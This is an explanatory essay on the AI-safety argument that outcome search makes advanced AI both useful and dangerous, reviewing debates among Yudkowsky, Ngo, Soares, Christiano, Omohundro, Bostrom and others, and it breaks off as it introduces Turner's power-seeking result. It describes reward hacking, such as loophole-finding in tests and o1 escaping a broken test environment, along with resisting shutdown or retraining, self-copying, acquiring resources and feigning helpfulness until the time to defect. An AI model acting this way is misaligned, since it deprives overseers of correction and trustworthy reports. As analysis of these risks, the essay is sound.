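# The argument that what makes advanced AI useful is what makes it dangerous

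## What does the argument say?

AI risk researchers disagree about whether an AI can be both highly capable and safe. One argument holds that these aims fundamentally conflict. On this view, advanced AI is valuable because it can search for ways to reach an outcome and keep going past obstacles, and the same ability makes it dangerous, so removing the danger would remove most of the value. People have debated versions of this argument since at least 2012.

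Suppose a drug company asks an AI to get a new medicine approved. The work takes years and little of it goes to plan. A hospital recruits too few patients, or the regulator asks for data that nobody collected. An AI that stopped and reported failure each time would be of little use. The company wants one that opens a second trial site, or works out from the regulator's past decisions which small extra study would be enough. But the regulator's demand for safety data is also an obstacle to approval. The AI could get round this by leaving patients with bad reactions out of the analysis, or by running different statistical tests until one gave a favourable result. Nobody at the company wants it to do either. These options come up because they also lead to approval, and the AI would find them using the same skill it used to find the second trial site.

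### Searching for outcomes

That skill is *outcome search*: generating possible plans, predicting where each leads, and choosing by the predicted result. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, a reference article on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), describes it under the name in its title. The system does X because it forecasts that X will lead to Y, and it prefers Y to the alternatives. So it needs a way to forecast what follows from each action and a preference over the results. Since forecasts are uncertain, a bare ranking of results will not do. The system also needs numbers for how good each result is, so that it can weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large one:

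value of a plan = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome given the plan) × (worth of the outcome)

Invented figures for the medicine case show how this goes wrong. Suppose the honest plan has a 60% chance of approval and the plan that hides bad reactions has an 80% chance. If approval is worth 1 and nothing else counts, the search selects concealment, which scores 0.8 against 0.6. If the score also includes a 10% chance that concealment badly hurts patients, valued at −5, concealment drops to 0.3 and the search selects the honest plan. The search worked equally well both times, but the first score left out harm to patients.

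People often use outcome search in ordinary life. In Arbital's example, they go to the airport because they want to be in Oxford, not because they like airports. A chess program also uses it, choosing moves by where they lead many turns later, but it considers only what happens on the board. Human plans can cross domains. For example, someone might make a chess move to win a game, win the tournament, rent a car with the prize money and drive to the supermarket for milk. The medicine AI would have to plan in the same way across statistics, hospital staffing, law and the habits of regulators.

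A system can also behave as if it were searching without doing any explicit search. *Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error, in which behaviour that earns reward becomes more likely. A program that learns the video game Pong this way may have no model of what happens when it moves the paddle. It may just repeat what won before, and its moves will still look chosen to win as long as the game stays the same. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, and his co-authors draw a similar distinction in chess between a neural network that proposes a move at once and a program that works through a tree of possible moves (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*). They count both as planning, implicit in the network and explicit in the program.

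### Agents, tools and oracles

An *agent* is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps in pursuit of a goal. The medicine AI is an agent if it books the trial sites and files the paperwork itself. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, models this on the thinking a person does to plan a trip from New York to San Francisco and then make it, or to work out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cut it down.

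Agency comes in degrees. Bengio and colleagues say it depends on intelligence, affordances (what a system is able to do in the world) and goal-directedness. A person with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant but have no affordances. *Goal-directedness* is, informally, how firmly a system steers toward a result when conditions change. A traveller who takes the train after the airline cancels the flight is goal-directed, unlike a ball rolling downhill. When some writers say that a strongly goal-directed AI "wants" an outcome, they use the word in the behaviourist sense, to mean that the AI reliably reaches that outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whether or not it feels anything.

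A *tool AI* gives information or recommendations and leaves the decision and the action to people. The standard example is Google Maps, which scores many routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. The example comes from a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, by Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Part of the critique survives as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Karnofsky described an agent and a tool as two short programs with the same first step, calculating the action that would do best on some measure. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool reports it, along with its likely effects and the next-best options. As a tool, the medicine AI would give the company a list of trial designs with the odds of approval for each.

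An *oracle* is an AI restricted to answering questions, such as "Will this trial design satisfy the regulator?" Karnofsky distinguished oracles from tools, though many people use the words interchangeably. In the discussions he had read, an oracle was an agent with its own goals that people had confined, whereas his tool had no goals. Carlsmith likewise allows that a system that can only answer questions may still be planning toward an objective when it picks its answers. He does not count a language model as planning when it writes an excellent business plan, unless it chose the words to bring something about.

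### The three premises

With these terms in hand, the argument is short.

1. The usefulness premise: the most valuable tasks for advanced AI need strong outcome search.
2. The danger premise: strong outcome search, aimed even slightly wrong, selects plans that harm people or resist correction.
3. The inseparability premise: no design keeps the usefulness of outcome search while removing its danger.

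Therefore nobody can make advanced AI safe without giving up most of what makes it worth having.

The case for the usefulness premise starts from the work people most want done. Carlsmith lists creating and selling profitable products, running scientific experiments, and achieving political and military aims. All of these require getting a particular result in a complicated world that allows few practice runs, and planning with a model of the world is a powerful general way to do that. He qualifies this point, because people have often assumed that a machine will need the same abilities humans use for a task, and he thinks those assumptions have a poor record.

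The danger premise rests on the missing term in the medicine example and on the fact that staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any goal. Researchers call these instrumental goals. A superhuman chess program searches intensively but threatens nobody, so the premise is plausible only for search that ranges over the real world, including people.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, that the usefulness and the danger are inseparable. Someone could accept the first two premises and still see an ordinary engineering problem. Speed makes a car both useful and dangerous, for example, and manufacturers fit brakes. Arbital gives two reasons to expect more trouble with AI. Many proposals for using an oracle have people ask it for plans and then carry them out, which reintroduces outcome search. And an AI that imitates a human planner must represent the planning internally.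 Even so, the article does not go as far as the third premise. It predicts that some attempts to escape outcome search will hit an "unresolvable safety-usefulness tradeoff", but adds that research on such attempts is not automatically doomed.

The argument differs from the familiar point that bad people can misuse powerful tools, which is true but needs none of the three premises. If the drug company used an AI to defraud the regulator, that would be misuse, and vetting customers might prevent it. The argument here concerns an honest company whose AI hides the bad reactions anyway. Carlsmith describes such behaviour as unintended but competent, more like a heat-seeking missile following the wrong target than a nuclear plant melting down. The two problems can overlap because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, someone could turn a non-agentic AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what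 to do next, doing it, and feeding back what happened.

### Two descriptions of one fact

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that usefulness and danger are inseparable in a review of Nate Soares's *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), an essay arguing that success at long, difficult tasks goes together with wanting in the behaviourist sense. Byrnes observed that people are pleased when an AI finds "out-of-the-box solutions" and worried when it engages in reward hacking, which means scoring well on a test or training signal in a way its designers did not intend. He takes these to be the same behaviour, because a system that looks beyond the expected routes to a result will find some that its designers like and some that they don't.

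*Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, which Anthropic published with the model's release in November 2025, gives an example. In one test, the model played an airline service agent. A distressed customer wanted to change the flights on a basic economy ticket, which the airline's policy forbade, so the expected response was a refusal. Claude noticed that the policy did allow a change of cabin, and proposed upgrading the customer first and then changing the flights, which the rules permitted for the upgraded ticket. The test scored this as a failure. Anthropic praised it as creative problem solving, but acknowledged that in other contexts, finding a clever way around an intended constraint could count as reward hacking.

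A follow-up test points the other way. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, quotes Anthropic's technical report on what happened when testers reworded the policy. Once the text made clear that the airline meant to prevent any path to a change of flights, the model stopped using the loophole, even though the testers had not banned the upgrade trick by name. This is weak evidence against inseparability. Nothing suggests the model had become any worse at finding loopholes, but the stakes were a plane ticket, and the testers already knew which gap they were closing. A company seeking approval for a medicine would need its AI to respect the purpose of rules whose gaps nobody has found yet.

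Byrnes does not think his observation settles the matter either. In the same review he names three solutions that might work in principle. An AI could want both to achieve its goal and to act with integrity, with the desire for integrity strong enough to win when the two conflict. People could design the AI's drive toward its goal so that turning on them never looks attractive to it, even in unfamiliar situations. Or they could decline to build AI that pursues long-term goals on its own.

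### Impossible, or merely uncompetitive

The inseparability premise has a strong version and a competitive version. In the strong version, no design can separate advanced AI's usefulness from its danger, even in principle. In the competitive version, the two can be separated, but developers build the dangerous system because the safer one costs more or does less.

Few people defend the strong version without a qualifier. Soares comes close when he writes that an AI succeeding at long, hard tasks without wanting things would be a contradiction, "or at least an extreme surprise". But this links usefulness only to wanting things. The conclusion that such an AI would cause harm depends on a further claim, that what it ends up wanting is very unlikely to be exactly what its programmers intended. Soares also advises people not to build such systems until they know how to give them the right targets,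 which suggests he thinks this may be possible.

Byrnes makes a similar argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI is artificial superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. He thinks an AI can do impressive things in only two ways, by searching for actions that achieve its goals or by imitating people. Imitation brings human restraint along with human skill, but in his view it cannot take an AI far beyond what people have already worked out. Superintelligence would therefore have to come from searching at full power, which he argues is ruthless by default. A commenter objected that an AI might learn to imitate the process by which people invent things, and pick up their social instincts with it. Byrnes replied that language models are good at imitating what a person knows at a given moment but poor at imitating how that person goes on learning. Either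 way, his conclusion holds only if nobody invents a technique for making such an AI less ruthless, and he notes that evolution made human planners less than ruthless.

An example from Carlsmith fits the competitive version. If people will pay well for tables, and the cheapest way to make one is out of flammable wood, then there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would pay as much or more for fire-resistant ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares use both versions in *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, a web supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They first argue that an AI both smart and passive looks hard to build, and then that even if someone built one, "passivity is in tension with usefulness."

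A single working design for safe, useful AI, however expensive, would refute the strong version. To refute the competitive version, the design would also have to compete on price and performance, or governments would have to change the terms of the competition, as fire codes do for furniture.

Critics reject different premises of the argument. Karnofsky denies inseparability, since his tool does all the calculating and then shows people the result instead of acting on it. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) denies the usefulness premise as it applies to any single broad agent, because he expects many AI services with bounded jobs to do the same work together. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) deny inseparability with a design called Scientist AI, in which one part only estimates how likely statements are to be true,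 and any pursuit of goals is left to ordinary program code that people can inspect. Those who favour limited agents deny the danger premise, because they think a strong planner can accept correction and care about honesty as well as results.

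## Why would hard tasks require an AI to search for ways to reach an outcome?

The main defenders of the usefulness premise work, or have worked, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was called the Singularity Institute when Karnofsky criticised it in 2012. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and Soares later led it. Between 2021 and 2025, they and two colleagues argued for the premise four times, from different starting points. Because they share much of their background, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

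### A task big enough to matter

In September 2021 Yudkowsky argued the point with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in a series of online chats, starting with what the AI would be used for. He expected that only a few groups would have artificial general intelligence for the first three months to two years after it existed and could scale to dangerous levels. After that, he thought, many groups would have it, and one of them would scale it up far enough to destroy the world. One of the first groups would therefore have to use its own AI to prevent this, and he called such an intervention a pivotal act. He reasoned that if people could do this without superhuman AI, they could do it already, and he knew of nothing that would work. His usual example was to build self-replicating nanomachines that melt the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on. He said this was not his real plan, only a guide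 to how much power an adequate plan would need.

That standard rules out most easy ways of making AI safe. Ngo kept proposing weaker systems, and Yudkowsky kept asking what anyone would do with them. He compared them to a rock, which is very safe but can't save the world.

Ngo's own candidate was research on AI alignment. He classed it as solving intellectual problems, which he thought less dangerous than achieving outcomes in the world. He argued that an AI trained only to prove theorems might become far better at it than any human without acquiring goals about anything outside mathematics. Yudkowsky partly agreed. If a machine-checkable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, would somehow save the world, he thought a plausible way to get one was to build a shallow system that had memorised a vast number of proof patterns and searched deeply through combinations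 of them. But he thought even that system would need something to direct its search, because mathematicians also pursue goals when they prove one result in order to reach another.

But nobody knows of a theorem that would save the world, and Yudkowsky thought science was harder than proving theorems. People have to understand and judge the results, and the AI has to model the real world to form hypotheses about it. The AI also has to design experiments, which already involves outcome search. It considers possible set-ups, predicts what each would show under different hypotheses, and picks one whose results would tell the hypotheses apart. An AI that only analysed data from a particle collider that other people had built and run would not need to design experiments. Yudkowsky agreed that this would significantly reduce the danger, but he could not think of a pivotal act that such an AI would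 make possible.

Yudkowsky made his most general argument in reply to Ngo's suggestion that a mind might follow rules or obey as naturally as it pursues outcomes. He asked why a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer, and answered that the world is complicated, so even a simple goal calls for different behaviour in each new situation. A hunter with a goal and some understanding of animals can work out what to do when the situation arises. A rulebook that did as well would need an unmanageable number of entries. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds AI safety work, read the exchange and defended rules. He wrote that people who follow them are easier to predict and trust, and that others willingly accept less competence in return. That is a good reason to want rules, but Tallinn still concedes Yudkowsky's point that following them makes people less capable.

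Yudkowsky's claim was about which systems current training methods are likely to produce first, and whether people will learn to build the safer kind in time. He did not claim that every other design is impossible, and he said his model of intelligence rules out very little.

### Fifty obstacles

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares argues from long tasks in general, such as large engineering projects, rather than from a pivotal act. Such plans keep running into unexpected obstacles, and he thinks the way to succeed is probably to become good at overcoming obstacles of every kind while keeping the same target. A worker who switched goals at each setback would rarely reach the original one. Soares borrows an example from Yudkowsky: nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry,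 loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in. He treats this kind of wanting as a matter of degree, so an AI can have some of it without being single-minded.

Some invented figures show how much depends on dealing with setbacks. Suppose the project to get a medicine approved will meet 50 obstacles, and a plan written at the start has a 95% chance of getting past each one, independently of the others. The chance of getting past all of them is

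0.95^50 ≈ 0.08

or about 8%. Now suppose that the team can usually recover when the plan fails, so that the chance of getting past each obstacle rises to 99.9%. Then

0.999^50 ≈ 0.95

and the project succeeds about 95% of the time. The improvement at each step looks small, but to achieve it the team has to rescue 49 out of every 50 failures.

That recovery could be a list of backups. If the original plan came with a fallback for every obstacle, and each fallback also worked 95% of the time, the project would succeed about 88% of the time. A second set of fallbacks would raise that to about 99%. No search would be needed while the project runs, as long as somebody knew at the start what was going to go wrong.

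Soares had already argued in a comment that nobody can know this for a large enough task. A programme of biology experiments written out completely in advance would have to branch, because each result calls for a different next experiment. With only two possible results per experiment, 50 experiments in a row give 2^50 branches, roughly a million billion. Storing the plan would take too much memory, and working it out would take too much time. The right response to a surprising result is often to rethink the subject, and the planner would have to do that for every surprise that might happen, while a scientist only has to do it for the surprises that do happen. Chess has the same difficulty on a small scale. No program can give a player the full list of moves before the game, so it has to analyse the board again after each reply.

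An AI could also recover from setbacks by habit. In his exchange with Ngo, Yudkowsky gave the example of a cat that misses a mouse. Small adjustments happen all over its brain, and together they help it catch the mouse next time, perhaps without any part of the brain comparing plans. He still counted the whole cat as a simple pursuer of outcomes, since it gets the mouse in many different situations. But such habits only help with obstacles that resemble earlier ones. Humans do more explicit searching than cats, which he thought was partly why humans have spaceships.

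The arithmetic shows that an AI must be able to recover from setbacks to complete long projects. To conclude that recovery requires a search for ways to reach an outcome, one must also claim that the obstacles will be too varied for lists and habits to handle.

### Why science has to be specified by its result

*Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (Barnett and Gillen, 2024) argues for that claim, but only for what it calls hard tasks. A hard task has an enormous number of possible courses of action, very few of which succeed. It requires a wide range of skills, including things the AI never did in training. People can describe it only by its result, because nobody knows the steps. The paper's examples are curing cancer and projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which took three years to produce an atomic bomb.

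The last property is that the request specifies an outcome rather than the actions that would produce it. Someone who asks a cook for a cake without giving exact instructions has made this kind of request. It is the only kind we can make for a cancer cure. We can ask for a treatment that removes all the cancer cells and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed, but we can't give exact instructions for producing one, because working out those instructions is the task.

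The obstacles in a hard task are as unpredictable as the steps needed to complete it. A team designing a fusion rocket has to test the steel it bought and perhaps renegotiate with the supplier or find another. A programmer trying to make code extremely fast runs into odd hardware faults that have little to do with programming. A mathematician whose results are too complicated to explain may need to invent a notation, as the physicist Richard Feynman did with his diagrams. The ways around these obstacles have nothing in common except that each still leads to the intended result. Barnett and Gillen conclude that an AI able to handle all of them must have some way to recognise which actions lead to success.

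They offer two reasons why the AI would work out its strategies as it goes. First, preparing for every possible obstacle takes far more computation than waiting to see which ones turn up. Second, a stored strategy fails when an entirely new kind of obstacle appears, whereas an AI that has stored the desired outcome can study the obstacle and look for a way round it.

They also give a definition of pursuing an outcome, using mutual information, written MI, which measures how much learning one thing tells you about another. For a goal that depends only on results,

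MI(actions; success | later state of the world) ≤ ε

where ε is a very small number. Once you know how the world turned out, finding out what the AI did tells you almost nothing more about whether it succeeded. "Get the medicine approved" is a goal like this. For a rule of conduct, the relation runs the other way:

MI(later state of the world; compliance | actions and near-term states) ≤ ε

"Report every bad reaction" is a rule about what the AI does, so a record of its actions is enough to show whether it complied, whatever the regulator decided a year later. Many tasks combine rules like this with a required outcome, as chess combines legal moves with checkmate. Barnett and Gillen think the outcome is the main driver of intelligent problem solving. That seems right, since a rule excludes some actions without identifying which of the others will work. The medicine company needs both the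 rule and the outcome, but the usefulness premise concerns only the outcome.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that an AI which has overcome a hundred obstacles in pursuit of a goal can probably overcome another of roughly the same sort. The case for outcome search depends on *new* sorts of obstacles, and success with familiar ones could come from habit. How much an AI can do by habit is an empirical question, and the answer has surprised people before. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he could not have predicted that AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for working out the shapes of proteins, would arrive in 2021 with general intelligence well below the human level.

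Barnett and Gillen write that some economically useful tasks, such as fairly simple programming, lack these properties. An AI can do such work and be safe. But they deny that an AI limited to such work could dramatically speed up research, by which they mean something like thirtyfold. At that speed, the AI would be doing about 97% of the work.

### The 2025 restatement

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in 2025 in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another page of the web supplement to their book, this time with examples from actual systems. They write that as developers train AIs to be more effective, the AIs "tend to get more driven". In one example, OpenAI's o1 model was taking a test whose environment was broken, and it got out of that environment to fix the problem. Nobody had planned for that obstacle, so a system that could only follow a fixed plan would have failed the test.

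They also cite measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which showed that the length of tasks AIs can complete had been growing exponentially. They say that longer tasks require more initiative. This repeats Soares's earlier argument, and METR's figures don't test it because METR measured only length. Their observation that AI companies are deliberately building agents because customers want them doesn't test it either, since customers may well want an agent for a job that a less driven system could do.

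### How agentic does the first capable system have to be?

Ngo did not deny that some level of intelligence would require what Yudkowsky described, but he asked where that level was. He used "agency" to mean, roughly, having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them over long periods. He expected AIs to become much better than people at understanding the world before they became much better than people at seeking power in it, and he thought people could use AIs for alignment research in the meantime.

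Ngo thought human beings were a misleading guide to AI. Humans evolved while struggling to survive, in societies that rewarded power. They also inherit very little knowledge through their genes, so each generation has to learn about the world afresh, which favoured general problem solvers. Developers can instead train an AI on mathematics or scientific data. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could already do some reasoning while showing little agency. Ngo imagined an AI trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days. It might be brilliant at finding patterns in the results, yet forget what it was doing if left to run for a month, because its training had never rewarded a long memory.

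Yudkowsky doubted that such limits would hold. As he remembered it, a language model called Transformer-XL had been trained on passages of about 380 tokens, or word fragments, and then handled about 4,000. Ngo replied that a factor of ten did not surprise him. Yudkowsky said that after seeing one factor of ten, a second would not surprise him either. He worried more broadly that abilities which look separate share most of their parts. For example, an AI that has only driven red cars is very close to being able to drive a blue one.

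Yudkowsky fully agreed with Ngo that people had already built AIs that beat humans at quite a few tasks without any search general enough even to attempt a takeover. He then raised the possibility of an AI that designs nanomachines the way a beaver builds dams, using a set of specialised abilities and never learning to learn in general. His answer to whether someone could build it was "Perhaps, but not by default." He considered something like it one of the more plausible ways humanity might get lucky, but he refused to count on it.

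The two men therefore agree that broader tasks demand more search, but they disagree about how much a given task demands, and neither had a way to measure it. Ngo's objection doesn't refute the usefulness premise for the broadest tasks, but it means the premise can't be applied to "advanced AI" in general. Anyone applying it to a particular task has to show that a narrower system, or one that remembers less, would fail at that task.

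How much that matters depends on whether the tasks below the threshold are worth doing. Ngo complained that Yudkowsky's starting point, the idea of a pivotal act, "builds in doom by default". He expected people to use the first such AIs to create wealth and scientific advances, in a world that was taking the dangers more seriously. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* similarly argues, against Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that people do not need to build AIs whose long-term goals they would be happy to see pursued extremely hard. In its view, the AIs that matter most to safety researchers are of intermediate ability, good enough to help make later ones safe. Yudkowsky thinks alignment research is a poor first task because it involves writing AI code and modelling human psychology in great detail. Ngo called this a crux, meaning that his wider view depended on it.

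### Answering "how do I get X?" without wanting X

In the comments on *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that Soares had overstated the link. Language models already suggest ways to get X and ways around obstacles, and with the right tools they will often get X themselves. If that is all wanting means, Christiano wrote, then a user can change what the AI wants by typing a different request. He argued that the case for danger depends on a stronger kind of wanting, in which the AI has a goal that people can neither choose nor test for, and he accused Soares's side of switching between the two meanings.

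Christiano suggested a way to tell whether a system wants X or is only skilled at connecting actions with consequences. The test is to ask it which action would produce the most X, then ask the same about Y. If it serves Y just as readily, it has the skill but no attachment to X. Christiano did expect more powerful AIs to want things, but for a different reason. He thought a system that earns high reward in a great many settings is likely to want reward, or something that regularly goes with it. On this account, wanting grows with competence at whatever developers reward and has little to do with the length of the task.

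Christiano also asked for an example of a task that no AI could do before it started wanting things. Soares had mentioned long novels full of foreshadowing, but Christiano saw no difficulty there. The task is long, but a writer can follow a known procedure of deciding what will happen, making a note of it, and planting hints while writing. Another commenter offered a test that Soares had proposed elsewhere, which was to train a model only on text from before 1991 and ask it what superintelligent machines ought to aim at. To pass, the model would have to realise that good goals are too hard to specify directly and think of an indirect way to specify them. Passing would take impressive original thought, but it would be little evidence of whether the model steers toward outcomes, so the test does not really answer Christiano's question.

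Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected to the argument about branching plans. Even if nobody can write the whole plan in advance, he suggested, people could ask the AI at each moment which action would be best. He described a six-month project in which a human reviewer rates how well each hour of the AI's work seems to serve the final objective. An AI trained on those ratings would learn to do things that the reviewer expects to turn out well, and would not need to care about month six at all. Greenblatt compared this to a short-sighted employee whose manager keeps redirecting him toward the company's longer-term aims. He conceded that an AI trained this way might perform worse, though he thought it unclear how much worse. He also said his account would no longer apply if most of an agent's power came from large amounts of reinforcement learning, rather than from imitating people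 and following code that people wrote.

Greenblatt's project still contains outcome search, with the AI, the reviewer and the manager sharing the work of comparing possible next steps by where they lead. A different commenter made the same point about *scaffolds*, program code that calls a model repeatedly and turns its answers into actions. Even if nothing in the model alone looks like wanting, the model and the scaffold together may form a system that pursues its target past one obstacle after another.

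Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, agreed that an AI whose wants people could see and control would be very safe, but replied that it would still want things. Soares's title links the ability to do long tasks with wanting, and doesn't mention hidden or uncontrollable wanting. Kokotajlo proposed settling first whether that ability brings wanting with it, and then whether people will be able to read and direct the wants of systems that outperform them. He thought a good part of the hope for a technical solution lay in the second question.

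This leaves Christiano's criticism standing, but as an objection to the danger premise rather than the usefulness premise. An AI that finds good ways to reach any target its users name is already doing the search that the usefulness premise describes. Whether it also has a target of its own, one that nobody chose and that outlasts the request, matters to the danger premise. Soares's essay doesn't separate these questions when it moves from overcoming obstacles to resisting shutdown, and a reader can accept that a useful AI would overcome obstacles without accepting that it would resist shutdown.

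The same ambiguity appears in two other exchanges. In one, a commenter said he could think up plans for destroying the world without wanting to destroy it. The reply was that planning without a particular want is different from planning without any want, and that a person who answers a question usually has some reason for answering. That is true of people but less obvious for a model, which might explain how to solve a problem without having any tendency to solve it.

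Another commenter pointed out that a chess program makes excellent long-term plans, yet does nothing to stop a player who tips over the board. The commenter argued that if the program wants to win, then knowing that an AI wants something doesn't help us predict how it will behave in the world, and if it doesn't, then long-term planning is possible without wanting. Soares had already allowed that chess programs want checkmate in a limited way. The example shows that "despite many obstacles" means little unless the obstacles are specified. A chess program can get past every kind of obstacle that arises on the board, but only those, while the obstacles facing an AI that runs a drug trial are not limited in this way.

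People may also pursue a goal hard for a while and then let it go. One contributor compared many of her own wants to a business that forms when apple pies are profitable and dissolves when they aren't, without anyone in it fighting to keep making pies. An AI that searched this way could be persistent during a project and indifferent to its goal afterwards.

### Designing and planning

One reader accepted Soares's argument for plans that have to survive surprises, but was not sure it applied to designing a machine. A designer can work from known physics and hand over a drawing. Others imagined an oracle that wants nothing and supplies the design for a fusion power plant, along with advice on materials and project management.

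One reply to this, from the same comments, is that a system able to produce a working design for a fusion plant has to anticipate what will go wrong and revise the design accordingly. It does internally much of what an agent does by acting, and may need to do it better because it can't try the design and see what happens. A second reply follows from the rocket example in Barnett and Gillen. Real design work involves testing and purchasing, and a drawing that ignores what steel is available is of little use.

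Neither reply removes the difference. Searching for a shape that meets an engineering specification is outcome search, but the outcomes can be confined to stresses and temperatures. The search need not range over suppliers, regulators or the people reading the drawing. How much it must range over them depends on where the designer's job stops. (Whether a plan can be dangerous when people carry it out themselves is a separate matter.)

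### Where the premise holds

The usefulness premise is strongest for projects where no one can write down the procedure, new kinds of problems keep coming up, and people cannot solve them because they are too slow or do not understand the work. Curing cancer at thirty times the present speed is such a project, because when an AI does 97% of the work, there are not enough people to help it with 49 out of every 50 problems. Running a company for a year without the owners' involvement would be another.

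The argument is weak for predicting the shapes of proteins, analysing existing data, and writing simple code. It is also weak for short jobs, because a fixed plan with a 95% chance of getting past each obstacle has a better than even chance of getting past as many as 13 of them. Long jobs with a known procedure are also weak examples, because length alone doesn't create a need for search. Theorem proving is harder to classify, because it can take a great deal of search, but a proof checker defines success completely and the search can stay inside mathematics.

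Many valuable projects fall between these groups, and the answer for them depends on how practical it is for people to handle the setbacks. The medicine company could use an AI that reads each day's problems and recommends a response, with staff who judge the recommendation and adjust the plan. The AI and the staff would then share the search for ways to reach the outcome, and the AI would need to do less of it if the staff can keep up.

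The word "most" is the least supported part of the premise. Yudkowsky cared only about the hardest tasks because he thought someone would have only a few months or years of safety in which to save the world. Readers who doubt that timetable can count many easier tasks as valuable, and nobody in this debate has shown that an AI needs strong outcome search for those tasks.

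## Why would the same search be dangerous?

Suppose some of the work people most want from AI does need strong outcome search. The danger premise holds that such search, aimed even slightly wrong, selects plans that harm people or resist correction. The argument for this premise starts with an AI whose goal differs from what people want, either because they described it badly or because training taught the AI something else. Its search then finds plans that satisfy this goal in ways nobody foresaw. Whatever the goal, many of those plans include the same useful steps, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. People who try to correct the AI would interrupt those steps, so the search would favor plans that get around them.

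### Strong search finds the gaps in a goal

The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined asking a superintelligent AI to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, it gives every living person tumours because that is the fastest way to test its candidate drugs. Thorstad (2026), a critic of the argument, quotes this example in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* alongside two real experiments. In one, a program earned reward for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In the other, researchers wanted a program to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom face. It learned to flip the red brick over instead.

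Some invented figures show why the strength of the search matters. Suppose one plan in a thousand exploits a gap in the goal and scores higher than any honest plan. An AI that considers ten plans has about a 1% chance of coming across such a plan. For an AI that considers 5,000, the chance is

1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 0.993

or more than 99%, and it will choose the plan because it scores best. The goal is equally flawed in both cases. A goal that worked well in a weak system can therefore fail in a strong one.

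Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that a highly intelligent AI might understand exactly what people meant and still pursue something else. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach an end, and he held that almost any level of it could be combined with almost any final goal. His claim was about what is possible. He allowed that people might build a superintelligence that values human welfare, although he thought one that only calculates digits of pi would probably be easier to build.

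Thorstad thinks Russell's example depends on an outdated picture in which people have to write a machine's goals as simple formulas. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, and when he asked about giving everyone tumours, it refused and explained why. The answer counts against the crudest version of the danger, in which an AI has only a literal instruction to go by. It is weaker evidence about what an AI would do during a long project, because the model didn't have to search for a plan that worked and only had to judge one that Thorstad had already described as a plan to harm people.

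### Steps that help with almost any goal

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless their designers explicitly counteract them. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of a talk on the paper, illustrates these tendencies with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess when it is switched off, so plans that let someone switch it off score badly. More computing power and energy would help it play, so it takes them, and its goal gives no weight to the harm to their previous owners. It also breaks into other machines to copy itself.

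*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later page on Omohundro's website, describes a case in which people want the chess robot to play checkers as well, with no threat to switch it off. The robot resists because it would then play less chess. An AI that judges corrections by its current goal can therefore have a reason to oppose even a mild one.

Omohundro doubted that simple prohibitions would help. Designers might give an AI something like nausea at the thought of changing its own code, but it could still build a second AI to run the improved code. The prohibition has the same weakness as the original goal. It rules out one action, and the search finds another with the same result.

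Omohundro's robot is dangerous because, unlike an ordinary chess program, it can also predict what happens when a person reaches for the switch.

Bostrom generalized the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things because they raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He listed survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

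He attached conditions to most of these. An agent has this reason to survive only if its goal extends into the future. Software that can copy itself may not need any particular copy to survive. An agent might even change its own goals, for instance so that others can trust it in a deal. Resources are not worth pursuing when they are too hard to get or when rivals already hold them.

But an AI with a modest goal may still make ambitious plans. Bostrom imagined an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check the count repeatedly, because each check makes it slightly more certain that it succeeded. It would keep checking as long as its goal included no penalty for using resources and it had nothing better to do. Even a small penalty for each check would eventually stop it.

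An AI can also behave well for a time because doing so serves its goal. An AI that wants to calculate digits of pi might help people while that gets it more digits, then turn against them once it expects to get more that way. Someone who saw only the helpful period could mistake it for an AI that cared about people.

### Four possible endings

Bostrom did not say how wide a range of goals he meant. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) made the idea precise, and a small case shows how it works.

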